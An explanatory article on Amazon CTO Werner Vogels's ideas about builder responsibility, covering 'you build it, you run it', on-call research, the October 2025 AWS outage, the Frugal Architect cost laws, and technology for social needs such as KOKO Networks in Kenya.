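# Werner Vogels on the engineer's responsibility and building technology responsibly

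## Who Vogels is, and the rule that builders run what they build

Werner Vogels is a computer scientist and the chief technology officer (CTO) of Amazon. He holds a doctorate from the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and spent a decade at Cornell University working on distributed systems, software that runs across many computers and must keep working when some fail. He joined Amazon in September 2004 as director of systems research and became CTO in January 2005, according to Spider's Web's *"AI nie zna prawdy". Współtwórca potęgi Amazona ostrzega* (2026), a Polish interview with him. From 2012 to 2025 he gave the closing keynote at re:Invent, the annual conference of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. In December 2025 he told the audience that this keynote was his last, that stopping was his own decision, and that he was not leaving the company, according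 to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon CTO Werner Vogels foresees rise of the ‘renaissance developer’* (2025). Amazon (2026) still named him as CTO in late November 2026.

For two decades Vogels has argued that the people who build a system are responsible for what it does in use, including its reliability, cost, energy use and effects on others. He uses "builders" to mean anyone who designs, writes or deploys a technical system. The earliest version of his argument, from 2006, was about operations, "you build it, you run it." He set out his advice on cost as seven laws in 2023, and in 2025 he summed up his advice on AI-written code as "you build it, you own it." Vogels is an executive at Amazon, which sells cloud computing and AI, and most accounts of how the 2006 rule works there come from the company itself.

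### One team per service

The rule comes from ACM Queue's *A Conversation with Werner Vogels*, an interview by Jim Gray, a Turing Award winner who then worked at Microsoft. Vogels told Gray that Amazon had started as one large program, Obidos, which ran on a web server and talked to a database. Over the years Obidos grew to run the whole shop, from displaying pages to reviews and recommendations. By 2001 it could no longer grow. Parts that needed to expand separately shared resources with code their developers did not know, and many teams shared the databases behind them, so there was, in Vogels's words, "no clear ownership".

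Amazon split the program into services, smaller programs that each keep their own data and let other programs reach it only through a published interface. This lets a service's team change how it stores data without asking the rest of the company. By 2006, Amazon's front page used more than 100 services. Each had one team that scoped, designed, built and operated it.

The technical split matters to the moral claim because a team can fairly be held responsible for a program only if other people cannot interfere with it and break it. Teams working on Obidos had no such protection.

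In what Vogels called the traditional model, developers finish their software, hand it to an operations department and forget about it. At Amazon, developers also run the software they build. Vogels told Gray that these operational duties had "greatly enhanced the quality of the services", though he offered no figures.

### How the feedback loop works

When a service fails, an alarm goes to the team member on call, who must respond at any hour. That engineer probably knows the code and can look for the cause instead of only restarting the machine. The engineer also loses sleep and some of the next day's work to the fault. The team hears from customers too. At the time, many Amazon employees worked in customer service for a period every two years, taking calls and answering emails. The same people then decide what goes into the next version, and by then they have both the knowledge and the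 motive to remove the fault. In a second interview, fourteen years after Gray's, Vogels told Tom Killalea, who had joined Amazon in 1998, that an alarm at 4 am gives people more motivation to fix their systems. That motivation is most of why the rule works, though Vogels said he always jokes about it.

Suppose a shop's program for sending order confirmations runs out of memory at 3 am twice a week. Restarting it takes half an hour, while fixing it properly would take a developer eight hours.

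- With a separate operations department, an operator restarts the program and files a ticket. The developers have new features to deliver, and the fault costs them nothing, so the ticket sits. After twenty weeks the operators have spent twenty hours on restarts.
- With an owning team, the developer who wrote the program does the restart. On the second night she remembers that it loads the whole day's orders at once. The repair pays for itself after sixteen failures, or eight weeks, even if nobody counts the lost sleep or the customers who got no confirmation. She makes it that week.

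Each failure takes half an hour of someone's time in both firms, but in only one firm can that person stop the failures.

But this feedback loop only covers problems that reach the team as an alarm or a complaint. Vogels told Killalea that Amazon's retail engineers once spent a year on performance, another on removing single points of failure, and then a year on efficiency, which "failed completely". Customers notice a slow page, but they don't notice when a search system uses three times the machines it needs, and no alarm alerts the engineers.

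### Evidence from other companies

There is little independent research on the rule. The most direct study is *DevOps Team Structures* by López-Fernández, Díaz and colleagues (2021). DevOps is the movement to bring software development and operations together. The researchers interviewed 46 people at 31 companies, sorted the companies by how they arranged the work, and collected figures on delivery. They observed that where developers and operators have different managers, the developers put new features first and the operators put stability first, which supports the mechanism in the example.

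| Arrangement | Companies | Mean time for a code change to go live (minutes) | Mean time to restore service (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate departments that cooperate occasionally | 7 | 306 | 99 |
| Joint team, staff still in separate departments | 5 | 312 | 204 |
| Development team with operations experts added | 6 | 152 | 90 |
| Full "you build it, you run it" team | 12 | 84 | 75 |

Companies nearer the bottom of the table delivered changes to customers faster, a fairly solid result for a sample this size (rank correlation −0.505, p = 0.004). It is the less interesting result, because removing a handover between departments should save time whether or not anybody learns from failures.

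Recovery time bears more directly on Vogels's claim, but the evidence there is weaker. The overall correlation is −0.382 (p = 0.037). But separate departments restored service in 99 minutes on average, compared with 75 for full teams, and in pairwise tests recovery time differed significantly only between full teams and joint teams. When López-Fernández and colleagues instead used an algorithm to sort the companies into two groups, the difference in recovery was no longer significant (p = 0.077). They also left one company out of the statistics because its answers were ambiguous and its numbers atypical. It had a full "you build it, you run it" team and took 960 minutes to recover. With that company included, the full teams' average would be about 143 minutes, worse than that of the separate departments. The tests work on ranks, so a single company affects them much less than it affects the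 average, but the recovery times in the last column are still not strong evidence.

The study is also correlational. Companies with better engineers may both adopt the rule and recover faster. The figures came from interviews, and only eight of the 46 interviewees were developers.

*Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) describes a much larger survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals for DORA, a long-running research programme on software delivery. That year's survey focused on AI-assisted development and does not settle who should operate the resulting software.

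### The cost to the people on call

The delivery figures don't measure how the rule affects engineers who are on call at night. Research on on-call work is relevant here, though it covers many occupations and software engineers are at most a minority of the people studied. *The Cost of Inadequate Sleep among On-Call Workers in Australia* reports that 66% of 211 on-call workers said they regularly slept less than seven hours on workdays, and 80% said they did during periods on call. *The Impact of on-Call Work for Partners’ Sleep, Relationship Quality* notes that sleep suffers even when no call comes, because people don't know whether the phone will ring and worry about missing it.

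The feedback loop should give a team that fixes its faults fewer alarms, but the number of alarms may not be what wears people down. Ziebertz, van Hooff and colleagues (2015), in *The Relationship of On-Call Work with Fatigue, Work-Home Interference*, surveyed 157 Dutch on-call workers, about a fifth of them specialists such as IT staff and engineers. Neither the hours on call nor the number of calls predicted fatigue or trouble at home once the researchers allowed for age and general working conditions. However, workers who found the unpredictability stressful tended to be more fatigued. Nearly a quarter of the workers said an average duty brought no calls, and 31% of all the workers found it at least somewhat stressful not to control whether a call would come. The workers' experience of being on call accounted for a modest further 6.8% of the variation in fatigue. Since the survey covered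 a single point in time, it may also be that tired people find on-call duty more stressful.

Burnout is the more serious concern. In *Always available*, Renk and Sutter (2026) reviewed 17 studies of people who stay reachable outside working hours and found that more availability went with more stress, burnout and conflict between work and family. The link was weaker for people with autonomy and control over their workload. A defender of Vogels can cite this in support of his rule, because a team that owns its service can remove the cause of its alarms, while an operator under the old model could mostly restart things and file tickets. But if a manager fills every week with new features, the team gets the alarms without the control, and the rule just adds night duty, which in some places can be largely unpaid. Dutch law, Ziebertz and colleagues explain, treats on-call hours at home as rest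 time and requires compensation only for the hours a person actually works. About 45% of their sample were at least somewhat dissatisfied with their compensation.

People in small teams also have to be on call for longer. If six people share every hour outside a 40-hour week, each is on call for about 93 hours a month; with three people, it is about 185. Only 7.6% of the Dutch sample exceeded 168 hours, so the finding that hours do not matter is weak evidence about a team of three. A small team could share a rota with a neighbouring team or leave some alarms until morning. Sharing a rota weakens the rule, since some of the people who get up at night will not have written the code.

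### Scale and duplicated work

Another objection is that the rule suited the Amazon of 2006 but suits few companies now. Humanitec (2023), a vendor with a commercial interest in the answer, says Amazon then had fewer than 8,000 employees and perhaps a few hundred developers on the web shop. It argues that asking every developer in a modern firm to master operations overloads them. It proposes platform engineering instead, in which a central team builds standard tools that other teams use to deploy and monitor their own software.

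Independent evidence supports part of this objection. López-Fernández and colleagues found some kind of central support group behind every arrangement they studied, including the full "you build it, you run it" teams, and judged it essential for keeping the load on product teams manageable. Even among mature teams, most needed outside approval before a change could go live. But a central platform is consistent with what Vogels described, since Amazon's teams in 2006 had shared monitoring and many self-service tools. A product team can use somebody else's deployment system and still be the one that gets the call when its own code fails. The objection applies to a stricter reading, in which each team also runs everything beneath its service.

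Vogels concedes that independent teams duplicate work. He told Killalea that Amazon's digital business, which sold e-books and video, did not need delivery addresses, but the order system required them. Changing this meant asking some 80 ordering teams, who replied that they had not budgeted for it, so Amazon let the digital business build a second order system. Vogels defends this duplication as a trade-off for speed. He admits to other inefficiencies, such as engineers finding an outdated interface on the internal wiki and starting to use it.

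His remedies are organisational. Principal engineers advise several teams at once and keep the overall design coherent, but they cannot give orders. Every Wednesday AWS holds a large operations meeting where a spin of a wheel decides which services present their past week, so every team has to come prepared. Vogels considers those two hours the most valuable learning he has seen, though he is an insider and gives no measurement to support this.

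### Failures between services: the October 2025 outage

Ownership by service is weakest when a failure spans several services. AWS had a large failure of this kind on 19 and 20 October 2025, which its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) describes in unusual detail.

DynamoDB is a database that AWS rents to customers and that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. The machines behind DynamoDB change constantly, so AWS automated the updates to its directory entries. One program, the Planner, regularly draws up a new list of machines. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, put the latest list into the directory, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

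That night one Enactor ran unusually slowly. It had first checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, a second Enactor had installed a much newer list and was starting to delete old ones. The slow Enactor overwrote the new list with its old one. The clean-up then deleted that old list, which left the region's main address pointing to nothing. The automation could not repair this. Engineers identified the directory as the source within 50 minutes and had restored it by 2:25 am Pacific time, just over two and a half hours after the failure began.

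This much fits Vogels's rule reasonably well. The defect sat inside one service, and people who understood that service could find it and mend it. (AWS lists systems and times and does not name teams, so the fit is an inference.)

The problem then spread to EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. EC2 tracks its physical servers through short leases, and the checks that keep a lease active need DynamoDB, so leases lapsed while the database was unreachable. When it came back, the lease manager had so many leases to renew that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this state. Engineers tried several measures before they cut incoming requests and began restarting the lease manager's machines at 4:14 am. Once new virtual machines could start again, their network settings arrived late. Because the new machines did not yet respond,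 automatic health checks on the load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, took working capacity out of service. Engineers switched off that automatic response at 9:36 am. The event lasted fourteen and a half hours and ended at 2:20 pm, more than eleven hours after DynamoDB, the source of the original fault, had recovered at 2:40 am.

The owning teams could have prevented the second part to some extent. AWS has said it is building tests that exercise EC2's lease recovery and will limit incoming work based on the length of the queue, and both are jobs for the owners of a single service. But teams learn from the feedback loop through faults that recur, and this combination had apparently never come up. Somebody has to be responsible for asking what a service will do when another one becomes unavailable and then returns, and "you build it, you run it" does not by itself assign that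 job.

When Gray asked Vogels in 2006 what was driving him crazy, Vogels named the problem of making sure that all the separately built pieces work together, and said there were no simple answers. The principal engineers and weekly reviews are his later answer, and AWS had both well before the October 2025 outage. It had also had a warning. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier DynamoDB failure, on a Sunday morning in the same part of the country, that also spread to other services. The reviews did not prevent the October 2025 outage, but that doesn't show that they don't work, since nobody sees the outages they prevent.

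AWS's customers face the same problem with less power over it. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reported that the outage crippled the messaging service Signal for hours, and interpreted AWS's account as describing a single point of failure. Engineers then argued over redundancy, running in several regions at once and leaving the public cloud altogether (InfoQ, 2025). Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Northern Virginia lagged. However carefully a team outside AWS runs its own software, it can't repair an AWS directory entry. It can decide beforehand how much to depend on one region, but a second region costs money every month, even when the first one works.

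## Designing for cost and energy use: the Frugal Architect laws

To limit waste, which failure alarms don't detect, Vogels treats cost as a non-functional requirement, a standard for judging how a system operates rather than what features it has. Engineers already treat security and availability this way, setting a standard before they build and checking the system against it for as long as it runs. In *The Laws of Frugal Architecture*, the main text on The Frugal Architect, a website he set up on the subject, Vogels argues that engineers often overlook cost, and that companies can fail because they don't consider it at every stage from design to operation.

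### From the 2012 keynote to the 2024 relaunch

Vogels gave this advice long before he turned it into laws. According to *AWS re:Invent Werner Vogel Keynote Live Blog* (2012), he told the audience at the first re:Invent to "architect with cost in mind" and to let "business levers" control the system. An engineer from Pinterest, the image-sharing site, described cutting its running cost from $54 to $20 an hour. Amazon's chief data scientist then moved an image-processing program to a faster type of machine, and the audience watched the cost of processing 1,000 images fall.

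Cost came up again in 2013, but Vogels did not give it such a prominent place in a keynote for the next ten years, according to CloudZero (2023), which sells software for tracking cloud bills. By 2023 interest rates had risen and technology companies were cutting back. LeadDev (2023) reported that Vogels blamed the lapse on the cloud, which had freed engineers from the limits of their own hardware. Speed came first, and "we kind of lost this art of architecting for cost", he said. He presented seven laws in three phases: design, measure and optimize. In *Return of The Frugal Architect(s)*, Vogels (2024) relaunched the site with articles and a podcast about AWS customers, and argued that constraints, even self-imposed ones, can drive creativity.

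### Design: deciding what a system may cost

The first law is to make cost a non-functional requirement. In practice, a builder estimates what a design will cost to run before writing the code, agrees on a limit with whoever pays, and checks the cost against that limit during development and after launch. Otherwise, the company learns the cost from its first bills, when the expensive choices are already in the code.

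The second law is that systems that last align cost to business. The builder identifies what the company earns money on, perhaps orders in the case of a shop, and designs the system so that costs rise and fall with it. A rising bill is then not a problem in itself, and the builder instead watches the unit cost, which is the cost of running the system divided by what the business gets from it.

A hypothetical shop pays $12,000 a month for computing and handles 2 million orders, or 0.6 cents per order. A year later it pays $24,000 a month for 3 million orders, or 0.8 cents per order. The growth in orders explains only $6,000 of the $12,000 increase. Perhaps the program searches a customer's whole order history at every purchase, so each order takes more work as the records pile up. If that continues, the cost of an order will eventually exceed the profit on it. The increase could also have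 a good cause, such as a second data centre that the shop decided to pay for. Unit cost doesn't show which explanation is right, but a rise in it is a reason to investigate.

The third law is that architecting is a series of trade-offs. Cost, resilience and performance often conflict, and the builder decides with managers how much to spend on resilience and performance. Teams that skip this decision tend to respond to problems by buying more capacity. Cat Swetel of Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, told the 2023 audience that the company had kept "throwing more machines, more memory at the problem". Nubank hypothesised that its costs would stabilise if its systems did, so resilience and low cost can sometimes go together. AWS's guidance on applying the laws generally excludes security from these trade-offs.

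### Measure: meters and switches

The fourth law is "Unobserved systems lead to unknown costs." The builder tracks spending for each service and for the whole system, and puts the figures where engineers and managers will see them. Otherwise waste can go on for years without anyone choosing it. Pluralsight's *AWS re:Invent 2023* (2023) recounts Vogels's example of old houses in Amsterdam, where those with the energy meter in the hallway used less energy than those with the meter in the basement.

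Resource use is harder to measure in a cloud system than in a house. Mark Robinson, an infrastructure engineer at the company Plaid, told LeadDev that he liked the emphasis on efficiency but that most engineers "lack signal around it", because few companies can extract cost data in real time. Teams can also measure the wrong things. Mike Norton, who runs cloud technology at the American public broadcaster PBS, describes how the premiere of a Ken Burns documentary badly slowed its streaming service. Processor, memory and network use all looked normal, so the team kept adding machines. The bottleneck was arbitrary limits on things like how many files and processes a program could open. After the engineers raised those limits, fewer machines handled more traffic.

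The fifth law is that cost-aware architectures implement cost controls, because, as Vogels said, "you can't just rely on good intentions". Engineers divide the system into parts that can run at different levels, and add switches that turn off a feature, limit requests or reduce logging. Vogels wants business managers to decide when to use the switches, because customers may notice. Without such controls, a company that sees it is overspending can only turn down the whole service.

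### What a "nine" is worth

Vogels sorts the parts of a system into tiers to decide which to protect and which to turn down. His example is Amazon's shopping site. He returned to it in his last keynote, which Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, and gave each tier a level of availability. Engineers count availability in nines. "Three nines" means that a service works 99.9% of the time, which allows 8.76 hours of downtime a year.

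| Tier | Parts of Amazon's site | Availability | Downtime allowed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search, browsing, shopping cart, checkout, reviews | 99.99% (four nines) | about 53 minutes |
| 2 | Personalisation, recommendations | 99.9% (three nines) | about 8.8 hours |
| 3 | Nice-to-have features | 99% (two nines) | 3.65 days |

For the lowest tier, Vogels would accept engineers switching to another data centre by hand when one goes offline. He presents the tiers mainly as a way for engineers to talk to managers, who can't judge a database design but can judge a price for each tier.

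Suppose a feature earns $200 an hour (the figures here are invented). Raising its availability from 99% to 99.9% avoids about 79 hours of downtime a year, worth about $15,800. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% avoids only another 7.9 hours, worth about $1,600. If each step costs $10,000 a year, the company should pay for only the first. For a checkout page that earns $10,000 an hour, the second step is worth about $79,000, so the company should pay for it too. Engineers and managers have to work this out together, because the engineers know the cost of each step and the managers know how much an hour of uptime is worth.

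On the website, Vogels tells builders to optimize tier 1 "regardless of cost". That fits poorly with the first law. His 2025 version, in which the top tier also has a price, is better.

The targets are also harder to meet than they appear in the table. If a purchase needs all five tier 1 parts and they fail at different times, their allowed downtime adds up to about 4.4 hours a year. And if the page can't load without its recommendations, the checkout is no more reliable than tier 2, so engineers have to make the page work without the lower-tier parts. A service that was down for all fourteen and a half hours of the October 2025 AWS outage would have used up more than sixteen years of the downtime allowed at 99.99% availability.

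### Optimize: small savings and old habits

The sixth law is that cost optimization is incremental. Builders return to running systems, profile them to find which code takes the most time, and look for parts they can stop, shrink or move to a better-sized machine. Each change may save only milliseconds, but a busy service repeats the saving millions of times. Teams that treat cost as a one-off project miss the waste that builds up afterwards.

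PBS is the best measured case on Vogels's site. It used to add servers for big premieres and keep paying for them after the audience had left. It moved its platform to containers, small packages of software that start and stop quickly, and rented capacity that rises and falls with demand. Norton reports that in one year this helped PBS cut its compute costs by 86% while its compute usage and streaming traffic doubled. The cost per unit of computing therefore fell by about 93%. The 86% figure is PBS's own, published on a site that promotes the laws, and Norton doesn't say how much of the saving came from having fewer idle machines and how much from using cheaper ones.

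Vogels illustrates the seventh law, "unchallenged success leads to assumptions", with the engineer who says "We're a Java shop" and never asks whether another programming language would do the job with fewer machines. Builders should revisit such choices from time to time, because a choice that once worked can become an expense that nobody questions. Revisiting a choice doesn't have to mean adopting something new. In The Frugal Architect's *The Architects*, the founders of Watch Duty, which sends people emergency information during disasters, credit "boring technology" for letting them grow with confidence.

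### Does a lower bill mean less energy?

Vogels also links cost to sustainability. "Cost is a close proxy for sustainability," he said in 2023, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Amazon CTO Werner Vogels architects a more frugal future for the enterprise* (2023). He was a little more careful in October 2026. According to 钛媒体's *Werner Vogels谈亚马逊的AI理念*, a Chinese report on his visit to Shenzhen, he called cost a good approximate indicator, because customers who pay less use fewer resources and are usually more sustainable.

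The claim rests on how cloud companies charge. They bill for servers, data transfer and even milliseconds of computing, as *In the cloud cost is everything* points out, so a customer who stops renting an idle machine cuts both the bill and the resources in use. A company that owns its machines has already paid for the idle ones and has less reason to look for them. (AWS may rent the freed machine to somebody else, in which case the saving is a machine that it doesn't have to add later.)

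But a bill is a price multiplied by a quantity, and electricity use depends only on the quantity. In an example with invented numbers, ten rented machines each draw 0.3 kilowatts and cost 10 cents an hour, in a region where producing a kilowatt-hour emits 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide.

| Change | Monthly bill | Electricity (kWh) | Carbon dioxide (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $730 | 2,190 | 876 |
| Switch off three machines | $511 | 1,533 | 613 |
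| Negotiate a 30% discount | $511 | 2,190 | 876 |
| Move to an equally priced region with cleaner power (0.1 kg per kWh) | $730 | 2,190 | 219 |

Negotiating a discount can lower the bill as much as switching off machines, but it saves no energy, and the largest cut in emissions doesn't appear on the bill.

Discounts probably explain much of Pinterest's saving. The company shut down about 20% of its capacity after hours, but it also bought reserved instances, which are cheaper in return for a commitment, and spot instances, which are spare capacity sold at a discount. Its hourly cost fell by 63%, so if the nightly shutdown was the only cut in machines, most of the saving came from lower prices. The PBS result raises a similar doubt, because if "compute usage" means hours of processing, electricity use is unlikely to have fallen by anything like 86% while compute usage doubled.

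WeTransfer, a Dutch file-transfer company, fits the claim better. Vogels said that it cut carbon emissions from its servers by 78% in 2022. Its former technology chief says that removing unused storage and oversized machines saved both money and carbon. This supports the idea that cutting waste lowers both cost and emissions, but without the change in WeTransfer's bill, it doesn't show how closely they move together. A proper test would need bills and measured emissions for many customers.

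Cheaper computing can also lead people to use more of it. PBS had capped the picture quality on one of its streaming platforms to save money. When more efficient video files lowered its bills, it raised the cap from 720p to the sharper 1080p. Viewers benefited, but the higher resolution presumably offset part of the energy saving. Vogels encourages this kind of reinvestment, writing that today's savings "fund innovation for tomorrow".

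The second law can mislead someone who wants to save energy. Suppose the invented shop cuts its cost per order from 0.6 to 0.4 cents while orders double to 4 million. Under the second law this is a success, even though the shop's bill has risen by a third, to $16,000, and its energy use has probably risen too if prices are unchanged. A builder who cares about emissions has to track the total bill as well as the unit cost, and preferably the emissions themselves. AWS's own guidance recommends measuring a system's environmental impact, which is sounder advice than relying on the bill.

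### Choosing an AI model that is good enough

Vogels applies the same reasoning to AI, where his method is to experiment, measure and learn. In 2023 he said that not everything needs a large language model. In Shenzhen he argued that the top-ranked model may cost far more than the others, and that many customers who started with expensive models found a smaller one sufficient at a fraction of the cost. Customers can also run a model themselves if its developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produces.

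Whether a cheaper model is good enough depends on the cost of its mistakes as well as its price. Suppose a company uses AI to answer customer emails. A large model costs 10 cents per email and gets 2% wrong, while a small one costs 1 cent and gets 6% wrong (again, invented figures). If correcting a mistake takes $1 of staff time, the full cost per email is 12 cents for the large model and 7 cents for the small one. If a mistake costs $5, the large model costs 20 cents per email and the small one 31. The two cost the same when a mistake costs $2.25. The small model therefore suits routine questions about deliveries, but could cost more overall for refunds or medical advice.

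钛媒体 puts Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 at $200 billion, most of it for AI infrastructure, and AWS's revenue growth in the second quarter at 37%. This spending is consistent with Vogels's advice, which is about the cost of one customer's task, because Amazon can expect each task to get cheaper and still expect far more tasks. If that happens, frugal choices by individual customers won't by themselves reduce AI's total energy use.

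In *Tech predictions for 2027 and beyond*, Vogels (2026) expects energy costs to drive the search for new kinds of computer, because current models demand more chips, electricity and cooling. He points to Cortical Labs in Melbourne, which grows human neurons on silicon. A rack of 30 of its machines draws under 1,000 watts, against about 600,000 for a next-generation rack of AI chips. The two racks don't do the same work, however. The neurons have learned to navigate the corridors of a video game, which is much simpler than what a rack of AI chips does.

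### The seller's interest

AWS earns more when its customers spend more, so there is reason to be wary when Vogels tells them to spend less. He gave this advice in a year when customers were already cutting back, and he launched two AWS monitoring tools in the same keynote. CloudZero was delighted with the speech but still hoped that it was "not just lip service in a tough economic climate".

Vogels replies that AWS changed how people pay for computing. Customers pay for what they use and can leave when they want, and he considers scaling down even more important than scaling up. A company that sells on those terms has some reason to help customers avoid waste, because customers who feel overcharged may leave. According to Forrester's *AWS’s Silent Nod To FinOps* (2023), AWS also joined two groups in 2023: the FinOps Foundation, a body for people who manage cloud spending, and the group behind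 FOCUS, an open standard for cost and usage data.

The reply is only partly convincing. Reserved instances, which helped Pinterest cut its bill, require customers to commit themselves. AWS's cost guidance also recommends managed services, in which AWS runs more of the system for the customer, and those can make leaving harder. The relaunched site features AWS customers, so it is unlikely to include a company that saved money by buying its own servers. This doesn't make the laws wrong, and a customer can calculate its own cost per order and see whether a change lowered it. But the laws are more useful for deciding how to use a cloud than whether to use one.

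### Sovereignty joins the list

Vogels has since added another non-functional requirement, sovereignty, which means control over where data sits, who holds the encryption keys and which AI model handles the data. According to Amazon, chief information officers used to ask him mainly about controlling costs, but in the past year their first question has been how to deal with geopolitical tensions. He predicts that builders will design for sovereignty from 2027. Engineers will have to prove that a system meets its sovereignty requirements each time they deploy a new version, because an AI agent can now copy data to another region or swap one model for another in minutes.

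He also warns against too much isolation, because isolation is not the same as control, and advises companies to decide how much sovereignty each workload needs. AWS has a commercial interest here too, since it sells dedicated environments to customers with strict requirements. *Predictions 2027 and beyond* (Vellante, 2026), which is based on an interview with Vogels, adds that companies should know who controls their systems when a failure forces a switch to a backup, and what it would cost to leave.

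That requirement can conflict with the others. Keeping a copy of the data in another country may raise a service's availability from 99.9% to 99.99% but break a rule that the data must stay in its home country. The company then has to pay for a second site in the home country or accept more downtime. The rule may also prevent the company from moving the work to a region with cleaner electricity.

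## Choosing what to build: human need and social effect

A service can run reliably and cheaply without doing anyone much good, so Vogels also holds builders responsible for what they choose to work on. In his last keynote, according to Kazuya's transcript, he said that the United Nations expects 2 billion more people by 2050, and asked how they would get food, health care and an economic future. "That is on us," he told the audience, because technologists have the ability to help. (The UN's 2024 projection puts the increase from 2025 at about 1.5 billion, which hardly changes the argument.)

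This is a larger responsibility than "you build it, you run it." A team should fix the faults in a payment service it wrote because it caused them, but developers in Seattle did not cause a shortage of clinics in Rwanda. Vogels argues that they should help because they have a useful skill. Doctors have one too, though, and few people think that every doctor must move to where patients are poorest. His argument is a good reason to give human need some weight when choosing a job or a project, but a weaker reason to insist that anyone take a particular one. Most developers also don't decide what their employer builds.

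### Starting with the problem

Vogels makes the same case in "Now Go Build", an AWS video series in which he visits founders who use the company's cloud. He told Communications of the ACM that most of these young businesses work on problems that are hard "in the human sense" rather than the technical sense.

Vogels advises asking first what the problem is and whom a solution would help, and only then whether the solution needs AI or any other technology. In 2025 and 2026 he warned companies against adopting AI out of fear of missing out. A company that starts from that fear has chosen a tool before finding a use for it.

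Suppose a fifth of a clinic's patients miss their appointments, and the director wants an AI assistant to phone them. Staff first ask thirty of these patients what happened. If twenty say that the last bus leaves before the evening appointments, the clinic should change its hours. If most forgot, automatic text messages would probably be enough. The AI assistant is worth its price only if patients often need to discuss and rebook their appointments and staff have no time to help them.

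Older kinds of AI may also be enough. AWS's summary of Vogels's 2023 keynote lists two examples, a demonstration of machine learning for radiology and a talk by Rebecca Portnoff, head of data science at Thorn. Thorn is an American non-profit that builds software for finding images of child sexual abuse. The summary includes no results for either example.

Judging a tool like Thorn's requires knowing how many innocent images it flags as well as how many abusive ones it finds. In an invented example, 100 out of a million uploaded images are abusive, and a program catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It therefore flags 99 abusive images and about 1,000 innocent ones. Such a program could still be very valuable, but somebody has to check its results before anyone calls the police.

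### Rwanda's map of walking distances

Vogels said in 2025 that Rwanda's Ministry of Health had "totally" blown him away. Its health intelligence centre collects data from four tiers of health facilities, on subjects ranging from disease outbreaks to maternal health, and displays it in near real time. The ministry also models which parts of the country are more than a 30-minute walk from a healthcare provider, and uses the results to decide where to put new maternal health facilities.

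This is a good example of his advice because the data informs a decision the ministry was going to make anyway, and the ministry has the power to act on it. Vogels described how the ministry uses the map but did not say how many women now live closer to care or whether fewer die in childbirth. Walking time is also only a rough measure of access, since a clinic twenty minutes away doesn't help much if it has no midwife at night.

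### KOKO's cooking fuel

In the same keynote, Vogels praised KOKO Networks, a company in Nairobi. Many people there earn too little in a day to buy both food and cooking gas, so they burn charcoal, which fills their homes with smoke. KOKO built machines that dispense small amounts of ethanol into a canister for its own stove. In The Independent's *'I can't afford cooking gas'*, one customer said she could not afford $8 to refill a gas cylinder but could buy enough KOKO fuel to cook for about 30 cents.

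According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), KOKO reached about 1.3 million households, had more than 3,000 machines, and raised over $300 million from investors. That is at least $230 of investment per household.

KOKO shut down less than two months after Vogels's speech. It had sold fuel and stoves below cost and planned to cover the difference by selling carbon credits, each representing a tonne of avoided carbon dioxide. Credits fetched the best prices in markets such as the international scheme for airlines, but to sell there KOKO needed a letter from the Kenyan government, in effect promising that Kenya would not count the same reductions towards its own climate target. The government refused, and the Kenyan companies entered insolvency proceedings on 1 February 2026. The British subsidiary that sold the credits followed on 19 February, according to PwC's *Koko Networks (UK) Limited* (2026).

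KOKO blamed the government, which it said had agreed to provide the letter as part of an investment pact. Energy Connects' *How a Company Collapse Is Denting Trust in Carbon Markets* (2026) reported that rivals questioned whether that agreement was ironclad. Kenya's trade minister gave a different reason in African Business' *KOKO failure brings cookstove carbon credit model into question* (2026), saying that KOKO's credits would have used up all the credits Kenya could sell abroad.

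That explanation makes the number of credits important, and there is reason to think KOKO claimed too many. Burning wood adds less carbon dioxide to the air over time if new trees replace the old ones, so a company should claim credit only for the share of wood that does not grow back. Tom Price, who has worked on cookstove projects for eight years, says KOKO put this share at 93% when the right figure for cities like Nairobi was 38%. Using his figure would cut KOKO's roughly 15 million credits to about 6 million. At about $15 each, the price of airline credits just before the collapse, they would have been worth about $92 million instead of $225 million.

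Price's second complaint is that KOKO based its claims about fuel use on surveys, although its machines recorded every litre customers bought. The latest survey covered 159 of almost 900,000 households, according to *KOKO Networks’ cookstove carbon credits in Kenya were “largely hot air”* (REDD-Monitor, 2026). Price says KOKO refused when Kenya's environment authority asked it to use the sales data. REDD-Monitor is a critic of carbon trading in general, and KOKO has denied issuing more credits than its products justified. But over-crediting is common in the industry. Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya (2024), in *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies*, compared five crediting methods with published research and found that the projects in their sample had claimed about nine times too many credits. The same researchers favour clean fuels over slightly better wood stoves, so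 their results cast more doubt on KOKO's credit calculations than on its product. Price himself says the stoves worked well.

The customers lost the most from the shutdown, and many learned of it by text message. Margaret Auma, who cannot afford gas, asked whether she was supposed to go back to burning charcoal in a one-room house. MIGA's *KOKO clean cooking projects* describes insurance that the World Bank Group had offered on KOKO's investment in Kenya for up to 15 years, against risks including breach of contract, but the households had no comparable protection.

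The design made this worse. KOKO's stoves took fuel only from KOKO's canisters, which people could fill only at KOKO's machines, so a working stove became useless when the company failed. Vogels has told engineers for years that "everything fails all the time". A builder who applied that to the company as well as its servers might have let other suppliers fill the canisters. (A closed system did make sales easy to record, though KOKO apparently made little use of that in counting its credits.)

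In July 2026, KOKO's administrators offered its patents, software, Indian factory and fuel network to buyers able to spend more than $15 million, according to a later allAfrica report. By October they had found nobody willing to pay a meaningful price for the carbon credits, Business Daily's *PwC fails to secure buyer for Koko’s carbon credits* reported. Ngugi (2026), in *Moto Nzuri, the New Bioethanol ATM Picking Up Where KOKO Left Off*, describes another Kenyan business continuing with a similar system of a stove, a reusable canister and refill machines.

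### HARA's records for farmers

The first episode of "Now Go Build" was about HARA, an Indonesian company that collects data on small farmers so that banks will lend to them. Vogels said that without it, the poorest farmers borrow from loan sharks at 60% interest.

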